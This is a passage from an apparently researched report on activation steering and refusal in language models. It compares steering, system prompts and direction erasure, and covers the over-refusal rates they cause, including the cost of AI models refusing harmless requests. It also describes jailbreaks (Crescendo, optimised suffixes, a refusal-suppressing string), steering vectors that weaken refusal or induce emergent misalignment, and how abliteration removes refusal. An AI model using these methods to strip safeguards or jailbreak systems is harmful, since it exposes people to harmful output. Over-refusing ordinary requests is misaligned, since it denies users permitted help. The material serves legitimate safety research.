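| GSM8K (mathematics) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The WildGuard prompts come from the test set published with the WildGuard classifier and include jailbreak attempts disguised as role-play or research. Steering got the model to refuse these far more often than the system prompt did. But at the higher setting, refusals of safe prompts rose by 62 points and refusals of unsafe ones by 38.

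The system prompt had almost no effect on ability, but it made the model refuse more than half of the safe XSTest prompts, a higher rate than with steering at either setting.

O'Brien and colleagues also used Crescendo, an attack in which another model starts with innocent questions and works toward a harmful one over up to ten turns. The attack succeeded in 55.9% of conversations with the unsteered model, 32.6% at the higher steering setting and 29.4% with the system prompt. But in a second set of results, with what appears to be the same system prompt, it succeeded in 71.2%. O'Brien and colleagues attribute differences between their Crescendo baselines to the difficulty of using a model as the judge. The three-point difference is therefore very weak evidence that prompting works better than steering.

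Steering did well against an attack that appends an automatically optimised string of text to a harmful request. Fixing two refusal features at a value of only 4 cut the attack's success rate from 54% to 13%. The model's MMLU score fell by three points and its GSM8K score rose slightly. Weak steering may be enough against attacks that work by suppressing refusal, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't report over-refusal at this setting, so the full side effects are unknown.

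### Wrong answers without refusals

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in any of the benchmarks, so refusals don't explain the steered model's lower MMLU and GSM8K scores. The model attempted the questions and got more of them wrong.

The steered model scored 36.0% on MMLU, not far above the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. It chose option C much more often than any other. Its score on high-school world history fell from 81% to 27%, and on marketing from 89% to 41%. Running the model through the sparse autoencoder without steering gave 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K, so the autoencoder did not cause the low scores by itself.

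Benchmark scores may fall because Phi-3 Mini also uses its refusal feature for other things. To test whether the damage was specific to refusal, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature related to Western philosophy instead. This could lower scores even more than amplifying refusal did, and it led the model to write that the "artist and philosopher Alan Turing" had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage may therefore come from forcing almost any feature to an unusually high value.

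Phi models could also be worse than most in this respect. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) tested edits that suppress refusal in several models, and found refusal most entangled with general ability in the related Phi4-Mini. A broad edit lowered that model's scores by 22.4 points on MMLU and 28.1 on GSM8K, while a narrower edit with the same effect on refusal kept both scores within 2 points of the original.

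The results also depend on which feature is turned up. Fixing a second refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini at 12 raised refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts to 79.1%. The model also refused 19.5% of safe prompts and scored 76.9% on GSM8K. The main feature raised refusal of unsafe prompts more, but with much worse side effects.

Llama 3.1 8B failed in a different order, with its math performance collapsing before over-refusal became severe. With its better refusal feature set to 2, it refused 76.5% of unsafe WildGuard prompts, up from 59.8%, and 8.5% of safe ones, up from 3.1%. Its GSM8K score fell only from 78.9% to 76.6%, a fairly good tradeoff. At 3, it still refused only 16.2% of safe prompts, but its GSM8K score fell to 7.1%, so testing only for over-refusal would have missed the worst damage.

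*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same method to find features in two newer models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Turning up refusal in Qwen3-4B raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 40.5% to 54.9%, and refusals of safe prompts from 4.4% to 30.7%. At still higher strengths, refusals of unsafe prompts fell almost to zero. These figures come from phrase matching, so a model too disrupted to write a recognisable refusal would count as not refusing.

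### What this would mean in ordinary use

Test sets contain far more harmful requests than most real services receive, which makes over-refusal look less costly than it is. Suppose that a service receives 10,000 requests and that 1% of them are harmful, so there are 100 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones. If Phi-3 Mini refused each kind at the rates measured on WildGuard, the interventions would add these refusals:

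| Intervention | Extra harmful requests refused | Extra harmless requests refused | Harmless per harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 11 | 1,195 | 107 |
| Feature at 10 | 32 | 3,425 | 106 |
| Feature at 12 | 38 | 6,170 | 164 |

At the higher setting, the model would refuse about 6,860 requests, and only 1.4% of them would be harmful. Most of the extra refusals would be correct only if more than 62% of all requests were harmful. With either the system prompt or the lower setting, the model refuses about the same number of additional harmless requests for each additional harmful one, so the lower setting mostly increases both kinds of refusal in about the same ratio.

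The 1% is an assumption, and the refusal rates for harmless prompts are probably higher than they would be in ordinary traffic. Some of WildGuard's safe prompts imitate jailbreaks, and a typical request for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula would be less likely to trigger a refusal. But even if the increase in over-refusal were a tenth as large, the higher setting would add about 617 refusals of harmless requests to stop 38 harmful ones.

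*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system of classifiers for blocking jailbreaks that refused 0.05% of requests, or about 5 in 10,000, when tested on real traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system was built for a different purpose from general refusal, so its rate is only loosely comparable, but an operator used to that rate would be unlikely to accept thousands of extra refusals.

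Steering only the prompts that a classifier flags would avoid much of this cost, although the protection would then depend on the classifier.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Comparisons of ordinary, unsteered models give mixed evidence on whether refusing more harmful requests always means refusing more harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 models (r = −0.03). *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also finds no significant link across 72 models, although within some model families the more cautious versions refused more harmless instructions.

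By contrast, *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models that refused more of its harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of its harmless borderline questions (rank correlation 0.84). Differences in the prompts may partly explain why the three benchmarks disagree, since a generally cautious model is most likely to make mistakes on borderline questions.

The two results without a correlation suggest that training can change how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as how readily it refuses. Uniform steering changes only how readily it refuses. It pushes every prompt toward refusal, harmful or not, so it reliably produces refusals but doesn't help the model tell which requests it should refuse.

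## Why do steering vectors backfire, and why can harmless ones weaken refusal?

A steering vector is an average over many examples, so it can push an individual prompt the wrong way. Vectors for traits unrelated to safety can also weaken refusal, partly because they overlap with the refusal direction. Newer repairs undo most of this weakening in the few models that researchers have tested.

### Reversals

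Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often steering has the opposite of its intended effect. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one trait, such as a political attitude or a potentially dangerous tendency. To build a vector, they ran the model twice on each of 250 questions, once with the answer that shows the trait and once with the other answer, and averaged the differences in activations. They then added the vector to the model's activations on 500 new questions and measured how much this changed the gap between the model's scores for the two answers.

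On average, the gap moved in the intended direction, but on about a third of the questions it moved the other way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Even a tiny move in the wrong direction counts as a reversal, so many reversals may not have changed the model's answer.

Braun and colleagues also tried seven types of training prompt, which varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show the trait, or five worked examples. All seven produced vectors with a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. But the vectors could be very different, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Random variation in the questions can't explain these differences, because vectors built from different samples of 200 or more questions were almost identical (cosine similarity above 0.99). Joad and colleagues similarly found that quite different refusal directions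 had nearly the same effect.

Two properties of the training data predicted how well a vector would work. The first was how closely the differences from individual questions agreed with their average. Suppose three questions give the differences (4, 0), (3, 1) and (−1, 1). Their average is (2, 0.67), which points away from the third difference (the dot product is −1.33), so adding the average would move a prompt like the third question in the wrong direction. The second was how cleanly the activations for the two kinds of answer separated along the vector. In the datasets that were hard to steer, the two groups overlapped.

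*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis posted in 2026, develops this into an explanation. A steering vector applies the same shift to every prompt, but the model may represent the trait in a way that no single shift can match. The evidence is a correlation across datasets, from the same model and questions as the earlier paper. It is unclear how well results from multiple-choice questions carry over to free conversation.

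### Predicting what can be steered

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) looked for a test that could predict how well steering would work before anyone tried it. The test uses the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to see which word they would produce. Billa scored each concept by how often this gave the correct word, and compared the score with how far steering could shift the model's prediction. Across 24 simple concepts, such as whether a country is in Europe or Asia, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

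Part of that correlation comes from concepts that score zero, which hardly respond to steering. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, but at least 0.84 in the other three.

A concept can be easy to detect in a layer but impossible to steer there. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained classifier identified the answer with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering the early layers had no effect on the output. Finding a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts is therefore weak evidence that adding it will change the model's behavior.

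Billa also sorted the prompts on which steering failed into four groups:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | What the activations look like |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | They lie on the opposite side from the concept |
| Looks like a success | 10–35% | They match successful prompts, and the target word ranks second to fifth |
| Unstable | 10–27% | Later layers greatly amplify small random changes |
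| Low engagement | about 10% | They barely respond to any change |

Billa attributes the most common failure to the model lacking the relevant knowledge for that prompt. The percentages are ranges across three groups of single-word completion tasks, so they don't measure how often steering for a safety trait would fail in each way.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how much they would need to amplify a sparse autoencoder feature to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 points. Features with many close neighbours needed less amplification, perhaps because amplifying one also amplifies its neighbours. The rank correlation was strongest, at −0.55, in a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, and was no stronger than −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B. In a late layer of Gemma-2-9B, 46% of the features didn't reach the target at any strength tested. Khan and colleagues didn't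 measure side effects, so a feature that needs little amplification isn't necessarily safe to use.

### Trait vectors and the refusal direction

A vector that changes its target trait as intended can also affect how the model handles harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested this in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters (*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, 2026). They built vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, using the same kind of paired answers as Braun and colleagues, and added them while the models responded to 100 harmful requests. They repeated the test with two simple attacks that wrap each request in fixed text meant to discourage refusal.

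Steering typically changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points when there was no attack. During an attack, steering raised the attack's success rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the model and the trait. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised the success rate, which makes sense if they make a model more agreeable. It is harder to explain from the traits' meanings why vectors toward opposing LGBTQ rights and toward coordinating with other AI systems made the models more resistant to attack.

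The vectors' geometry explained the pattern better. Vectors that pointed partly toward refusal lowered attack success, and those that pointed partly away from refusal raised it. The table gives results for the attack that showed this most clearly. The second column shows the share of the variation between vectors explained by cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The last two columns show the average size of the change in attack success, in either direction, before and after Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from each vector.

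| Model | Variance explained | Average change, original vectors | Average change, refusal component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2% | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama-2-7B | 87% | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Gemma-7B | 87% | 5.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 13.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% | 20.6 points | 17.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88% | 12.7 points | 10.2 points |

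The fit is very good in every model except the smallest, but it is based on only about nine vectors per model, judging from the published correlation and p-value for Qwen2.5-3B. The same geometry seems to affect harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the vector against LGBTQ rights sharply increased over-refusal, while the self-awareness vector reduced it. Some trait vectors therefore produce the same trade-off as steering along the refusal direction.

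Removing the overlap with that direction eliminated only 16–24% of the damage in the five larger models. If the overlap were the only cause, removing it should have eliminated all of the damage. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on more than one direction, and that later layers may restore the removed component.

The way the effect was measured could be another reason. The variance explained is based on the difference in attack success between adding a vector and subtracting it. Damage that occurs in both cases cancels out of that difference but still counts toward the average changes in the table. Cosine similarity could therefore explain almost all of the difference between adding and subtracting a vector while leaving much of the total damage unexplained.

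### Finding the harmful part of a vector

In August 2026, two members of the same group published a more effective repair in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026). They also remove one direction from the steering vector, but they search for that direction instead of assuming that it is the refusal direction. They optimise it to keep the model's refusals of harmful requests as likely as possible, subject to two limits. Answers to questions about the trait must stay close to those the original vector produces, and refusals of harmless requests must not become more likely than in the unsteered model. The optimiser gives either limit more weight whenever the current solution violates it.

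Li and Kasneci tested vectors for three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) with no attack and with six kinds of attack. The table shows average attack success rates.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal component removed | Repaired vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

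For the worst combination of trait and attack in Llama, attack success fell from 51.2% with the original vector to 8.3% with the repaired one. The unsteered model's worst case was 4.7%. The repair also worked against three adaptive attacks, which search for a successful prompt. Li and Kasneci had left these attacks out of the optimisation.

The intended effect of the repaired vectors averaged 88% of the original in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly more than 100% in the other two models. The repair caused almost no additional refusals on ordinary instructions. On XSTest, the set of harmless prompts with alarming words, over-refusal rose to at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's rate.

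The limits on the optimiser were essential. When Li and Kasneci removed both for one Llama vector, attack success fell below the unsteered rate, but over-refusal rose by 50 points and the trait moved in the wrong direction. The search had found another way to make the model refuse almost everything.

It isn't clear why the repaired vectors made the Qwen models safer than they were without steering. In both models, attack success fell on average whether the repaired vector was added or subtracted. If the edit had added a push toward refusal, subtracting the vector would have pushed the models away from refusal and made them less safe.

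### Steering for compliance or JSON

A company would rarely steer toward the traits in those experiments. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two goals a developer might have: fewer refusals of harmless requests, and answers in JSON, a data format that other software can read. They built the compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. For the JSON vector, they compared prompts that asked for JSON with the same prompts without that request.

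Both vectors had the intended effect in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. In Gemma, for example, compliance steering cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%. But both vectors also raised the attack success rate on 400 plain harmful requests in all three models. The compliance vector raised Llama 3's rate from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2's from 0% to 11.5%.

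The compliance result is not very surprising, because the vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed. It was computed from harmless instructions instead of harmful ones, but adding it should reduce refusals of both. The JSON result is more informative because JSON has no obvious connection to refusal, but the size of the effect is uncertain. On a separate set of harmful prompts, JSON steering lowered refusal rates by 2–15 points when one model judged the responses and by 3–5 points when another did. The two judges also gave refusal rates of 25% and 86% for the unsteered Llama 3, so at least one of them is badly wrong about that model.

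Steering also made adaptive attacks more successful. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 77% without steering to 95% with compliance steering and 89% with JSON steering. Two weaker attacks also became more effective, but Xiong and colleagues tested those on only 50 requests, so an increase from 10% to 14% means two more successes.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering vectors weaken refusal mainly by changing how a response starts. A model that begins with an apology tends to go on to refuse, and one that begins with "Sure" or an opening bracket tends to go on to answer. A vector that makes the first few tokens of a refusal less likely could therefore change the rest of the response. To test this, they compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each token of the same responses. The predictions differed most in the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests,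 and then became more similar.

Xiong and colleagues also found that steering moved harmful prompts toward the region of activation space that harmless prompts usually occupy. In a two-dimensional map of one late layer of Llama 3, about 60% of the harmful prompts crossed the boundary with either vector. Such maps distort distances, and they treat theirs as an illustration. Both findings fit their explanation, but neither shows that the change in the first tokens caused the harmful answers. A direct test would be to steer only those tokens, or every token except those.

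They also tried to repair the compliance vector by changing the data behind it. Half of the new examples were harmless instructions paired with helpful answers, and half were harmful requests paired with refusals. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Measure | Unsteered | Compliance vector | Mixed-data vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, plain harmful requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| Attack success, adaptive attack | 73% | 93% | 76% |
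| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 0% | 1% |

The attack succeeded 73% of the time even without steering, a weakness the new vector couldn't fix. Steering had raised the rate to 93%, and the new vector lowered it to 76%, removing 17 of the 20 added points. On plain requests, it removed 31 of the 32 points that steering had added.

The results give much less evidence about whether the repaired vector is still useful. Llama 3 refused only 2 of the 100 harmless test requests before steering, so the vector's remaining benefit is just one fewer refusal. A test on Gemma, which refused 18% of them, would have been more informative.

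### Misalignment from steering

Some vectors do much more damage because they come from harmful training. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, it can start to behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this without changing the model's weights. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the copy and the original on the same prompts, and used the average difference between their activations as a steering vector.

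Adding this vector to the original model made it give harmful answers in all 16 categories of harmful request tested, although it had given almost none before. The steered model gave harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned copy, and its answers contained less irrelevant code. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers.

The effect grew with steering strength up to a point and then declined as the output became incoherent. It also varied considerably with model size and layer. Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the results mainly show that the model stopped refusing. They don't show whether it would also give malicious answers to innocent questions.

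The result from Cao and colleagues means that anyone who adopts someone else's vector needs to know how it was made. They deliberately started from harmful examples, so an ordinary steering vector wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

### Random directions

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors, not chosen to represent any concept, to several open-weight models as they responded to 100 harmful requests. Without steering, the models refused every request. In the main test, which used 1,000 random directions per model, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. The revised paper reports rates of 1–13% across models and types of request, down from 2–27% in the first version.

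In Llama, each random vector was three quarters as long as a typical activation. Adding one barely affected the model's knowledge, lowering its MMLU score by less than 1%, but still made it comply with some requests it would otherwise refuse. The effect was strongest in the early and middle layers and much weaker in late ones. It also varied by topic, with Llama complying with 13% of requests involving fraud and deception and 0.1% of those involving sexual content.

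Korznikov and colleagues then steered Llama with 1,000 sparse autoencoder features, most of them apparently unrelated to safety. The features again produced harmful answers to an average of 4.6% of requests, and 817 of them did so at least once. That many is unsurprising, since a feature with the average rate would be expected to produce four or five harmful answers per 100 requests. A more practical problem is that a feature's label doesn't show whether steering with it will weaken refusal. One of the most harmful features represented modal verbs. A feature for Portuguese made the model switch language, as intended, but also made it answer a request it would normally refuse.

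The harmful features had almost no cosine similarity with the refusal direction, which Korznikov and colleagues present as evidence against the overlap explanation. Random directions should also have almost none, typically about 0.016 in absolute value in 4,096 dimensions.

This doesn't contradict the results on trait vectors. Li and colleagues' vectors overlapped with refusal by different amounts, and the amount of overlap predicted their effects. A random vector overlaps too little to weaken refusal this way, so it must do so differently, perhaps by disturbing the computation that leads to refusal. Still, random vectors may have something in common. When Korznikov and colleagues combined 20 that had each stopped the model from refusing the same request, the combined vector did the same for many other requests.

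### Which way do harmless pushes usually go?

The experiments with random directions can't show that steering usually makes models less safe, because the models refused every request before steering. Steering that strengthened refusal would have left the rate of harmful answers at 0%, the same as steering that had no effect. Xiong and colleagues' test on plain requests has nearly the same problem in the Llama models, whose rates started at 0% and 2%.

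Li and Kasneci's results are more useful here because some of their unsteered models often gave harmful answers under attack. They also tested each vector in both directions, adding it to move the model toward the trait and subtracting it to move the model away. The table averages their published results over all traits and attacks, at the same strength in each direction.

| Model | Unsteered | Away from the trait | Toward the trait |
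|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 16.9% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 4.0% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 4.9% | 12.5% |

Steering the Qwen models in one direction made them less safe, and steering them in the other made them safer. Choosing the direction at random would raise attack success by an average of 1.4 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 6.4 points in Qwen2.5-14B, because the harmful direction raised it more than the other lowered it. The average increase is smaller in the model where attack success had further to fall, so part of this imbalance probably arises because attack success can't fall below zero.

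Llama-3.1-8B is different, because steering it either toward or away from the traits made it less safe on average. Its attack success rate started low, which explains why it couldn't fall much, but not why it rose in both directions. The increase grew with steering strength. At half the strength used in the table, attack success rose by 0.3 points when steering away from the traits and 2.0 points when steering toward them. At 1.5 times the table's strength, it rose by 9.0 and 23.9 points. This looks more like general disruption than movement along a refusal direction, which fits the finding that random vectors also had large effects.

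In a model that already refuses almost everything, a strong push is more likely to weaken refusal than to strengthen it. For models whose refusal rate could rise or fall substantially, the evidence covers only two models from one family and three traits, which Li and Kasneci chose because they are easy to steer. That is too little to say whether harmless vectors in general do more harm than good. The missing experiment would add random directions to a model that refuses about half of a set of harmful requests, then count how many refusals become compliance and how many compliant answers become refusals. It would also need harmless requests to measure over-refusal.

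## Why is erasing a direction easier than adding one usefully?

Erasing a direction is easier mainly because removing refusal requires the same result on every prompt, while safety requires refusing only the harmful ones. Adding a fixed vector doesn't help a model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, though it makes a model refuse everything about as well as erasing the direction removes refusal. Erasure also has fewer side effects than adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The usual ways of scoring attacks and defences make the difference in difficulty look larger.

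### Erasing, adding and subtracting

Directional ablation doesn't require choosing a strength, as addition does, because it always sets the component along the refusal direction to zero. Applying it a second time has no further effect, whereas adding the same vector twice doubles the shift.

Adding a direction requires choosing a layer and a strength, and a strength that suits one model can be wrong for another. Joad and colleagues looked for the lowest strength that made a model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping over-refusal below a set limit. *PatchBench* (2026) also tuned the strength separately for each model, to balance more refusals against worse answers.

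However, erasure has to cover more of the model. Arditi and colleagues added the direction at only one layer but erased it at every layer, since a later layer could otherwise write it back. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) follows the same procedure. Erasure is also less automatic in practice than it looks from the formula. According to Young, the results of abliteration depend on a layer and strength chosen by hand, because many tools erase the direction only partly or only in some places.

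Comparing two ways of removing refusal helps show whether the operation itself matters. Besides erasing the direction, Arditi and colleagues removed refusal by subtracting the difference in means at one layer. In Llama 3 8B, subtraction worked as well as erasure, and each method left a stock refusal phrase in 1% of answers.

But subtraction did more damage than erasure. Arditi and colleagues measured how well each edited model predicted the unedited model's answers to harmless instructions. Llama 3 8B's prediction loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 after erasure and to 0.441 after subtraction. Across all 13 models, the loss rose by an average of about 0.02 after erasure and 0.31 after subtraction.

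Suppose harmful prompts have an average component of 6 along the refusal direction and harmless ones an average of 1. Subtracting the difference, 5, moves a typical harmful prompt to 1, the harmless average, but it also moves a typical harmless prompt to −4, a value the model rarely or never produces by itself. Erasure moves both to 0, which is much closer to normal for the harmless prompt.

The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of erasure. Arditi and colleagues had chosen each vector partly because erasing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts, but they didn't check this for subtraction. They also didn't try smaller subtractions, which might have done less damage. Subtraction gave a lower loss than erasure in four of the five Llama models on a third set of texts, which paired harmless instructions with answers the models hadn't written.

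### Zero is not neutral

Erasure assumes that a component of zero means "no refusal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this is often wrong, because harmless prompts usually have some non-zero component along the refusal direction. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is the harmless average. Their edit removes the existing component, puts the harmless average in its place, and then adds a chosen amount of the difference in means:

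x becomes x − (x·r̂) r̂ + (μ(harmless)·r̂) r̂ + a·r

Every prompt gets the component of an average harmless prompt when a = 0 and of an average harmful prompt when a = 1. The table applies each edit to the averages from the example above.

| Edit | Typical harmful prompt (6) | Typical harmless prompt (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 5 | 1 | −4 |
| Erase | 0 | 0 |
| Affine edit, a = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 5 | 11 | 6 |
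| Affine edit, a = 1 | 6 | 6 |

Without the correction, erasing the direction can break a model. When Marshall and colleagues erased it in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, the model responded to a harmful request with a string of digits and word fragments. With the affine edit, it wrote a coherent answer. In the transformers that Arditi and colleagues tested, zero was apparently close enough to the harmless average for plain erasure to work.

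Erasure's main advantage is that it's predictable, because it sets the component to a fixed value regardless of its previous value. The affine edit also shows that this advantage isn't limited to removal, since an edit can set the component to a high value just as easily. Marshall and colleagues used their edit to turn refusal on or off in ten models, and it controlled refusal more consistently than addition did. The control was imperfect in Llama 3 8B, where harmful and harmless prompts had nearly equal refusal rates only when a was slightly outside the range from 0 to 1, at about −0.5 and 1.5.

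The affine edit sets every prompt to the same value, which is a drawback for safety because it deletes the difference between a prompt at 6 and a prompt at 1, which addition keeps.

### Refusal everywhere and refusal nowhere

If adding refusal were harder than removing it, making a model refuse everything should be hard. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested both operations on three small models in *What Drives Representation Steering?* They added a vector on harmless prompts to cause refusal, and subtracted the same vector at the same strength on harmful prompts to prevent it. They chose the vector with a procedure that weighted causing and preventing refusal equally, so it didn't favour removal.

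| Model | Harmless prompts refused after adding | Harmful prompts answered harmfully after subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 98.5% | 83% |

Without steering, these models refused at most 1% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to at most 4% of the harmful ones. Making them refuse everything therefore looks slightly easier than making them answer everything, but Cheng and colleagues measured the two differently. They detected refusals by phrase matching and harmful answers with Llama Guard 2, so an answer that was neither a refusal nor harmful counted as a failure to remove refusal. At least 14% of Llama 3 8B's answers after erasure were of this kind, so the difference in measures could explain most of the gap.

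Results are more mixed in larger models. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) selects directions by comparing activations instead of looking for refusal phrases in the output. It tests removing refusal on 512 harmful prompts and adding it on 512 harmless ones. The table shows the share of harmful prompts answered harmfully after removal, then the share of harmless prompts refused after addition. The figures for the plain edits are accurate to about a percentage point.

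| Model | Plain edits (erase / add) | Affine edits (a = 0 / a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% / 100% | 84% / 98% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85% / 70% | 78% / 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% / 79% | 81% / 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88% / 69% | 57% / 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47% / 100% | 78% / 98% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0% / 2% | 53% / 76% |

With the plain edits, removing the refusal direction worked better than adding it in three models and worse in two, while both failed in Gemma-2-27B. With the affine edits, turning refusal on worked better than turning it off in every model except Llama-3.1-70B. These comparisons also use a stricter measure for removal, so small differences mean little.

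Removing refusal may still be somewhat easier than adding it in large models. Siu and colleagues point out that refusal was easy to remove from the two models with at least 70 billion parameters but harder to induce. However, they added the direction at only one strength, and a larger one might have worked better. Two models are also too few to separate the effect of size from other differences.

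Removing refusal everywhere isn't generally easier than adding it everywhere, but a model that answers everything can still do all its ordinary work, while one that refuses everything is useless.

### A toy model of the threshold

A chat model already answers most harmless prompts, so an edit that makes it answer everything only has to change its behaviour on harmful ones. Applying the same edit to harmless prompts does little damage. A safety edit has to change the answers to some prompts and leave others alone. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats these as two separate requirements, with the steering equal to the refusal vector on harmful prompts and zero on harmless ones, and a fixed vector can't meet both.

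The following toy example shows what a fixed vector can do instead. Each prompt has two coordinates. The first is its component along the refusal direction, and the model refuses when this exceeds 4. The second is some other sign of harm that the model detects but doesn't use when deciding whether to refuse.

| Prompt | Coordinates | Unedited | First coordinate erased | Add 1.5 | Add 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
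| Plain harmful | (6, 2) | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Disguised harmful | (2, 5) | Answers | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmless but alarming | (3, 1) | Answers | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |

Erasing the direction makes the model answer all three prompts. A defender wants the model to refuse the two harmful prompts and answer the harmless one, but adding the direction can't achieve this. The model refuses the disguised prompt only if the added amount is more than 2, but it refuses the harmless one as soon as the amount exceeds 1. Between 1 and 2, it refuses the harmless prompt and still answers the disguised one.

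This follows from how addition works. If p is a prompt's component along the direction and a is the amount added, the model refuses when

p + a > 4, which is the same as p > 4 − a

Adding *a* to every prompt's first coordinate therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 4 to 4 − *a*. It doesn't change how the prompts rank, so a random harmful prompt is still just as likely to score higher than a random harmless one. A fixed vector pointing in another direction doesn't help either, since it also changes every prompt's first coordinate by the same amount. This would explain why the 11 directions that Joad and colleagues tested all produced nearly the same trade-off.

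Using the second coordinate solves the problem. For example, adding half of it to the first coordinate gives 7 for the plain harmful prompt, 4.5 for the disguised one and 3.5 for the harmless one, so the model refuses both harmful prompts and answers the harmless one. The amount added depends on the prompt, which is the basic idea behind conditional steering.

Real models choose words by probability, so a sharp threshold is a simplification. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) instead describes steering as adding a constant to the logarithm of the odds that the model assigns to a concept. This is like changing a prior belief without adding evidence. Suppose that a model refuses a disguised harmful prompt 2% of the time and a harmless prompt that sounds alarming 10% of the time. Adding a constant that multiplies the odds of refusal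 by 10 would raise these rates to 17% and 53%. The paper's experiments steered a model's persona rather than refusal, and its account applies only to a limited range of steering strengths.

Changing the threshold can still help if the old one was badly placed. Suppose a model refuses 30% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. Multiplying the odds of refusal by 20 raises these rates to 90% and 17%. The gap is much larger, although the model is no better at telling the prompts apart. This could be why weak steering sometimes helped in the experiments on turning refusal up. Siu and colleagues also steered five models that had lost most of their refusals through erasure or fine-tuning. Steering them toward refusal at the lowest strength reduced harmful answers by 10–20%, with little increase in refusals of harmless prompts.

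### How well the toy model fits

Arditi and colleagues studied a real counterpart to the disguised prompt in the example, a string that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing when added to a harmful request. On 128 harmful requests, the string lowered the component along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts, while random strings of the same length left it high. If a disguised request has about the same component along this direction as a harmless one, an edit that depends only on the direction can't distinguish them. This result comes from one string in one small model, and other disguises may work differently.

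The string worked partly by diverting attention heads, the transformer components that copy information from earlier tokens. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally copy from the harmful request, but with the string present they copied from the string instead.

Adding a refusal vector probably doesn't reverse this. An attention head scores the earlier tokens, then copies information from those with high scores. When Cheng and colleagues steered their three models but held all these scores at their unsteered values, steering lost only 8.83% of its effectiveness on average. So steering mostly didn't cause refusal by changing which tokens the heads copied from. We would expect this if addition changes the threshold, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test disguised prompts.

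The toy model assumes that refusal depends only on the component along one direction, and that more of this component always means more refusal. Real models depart from this in several ways:

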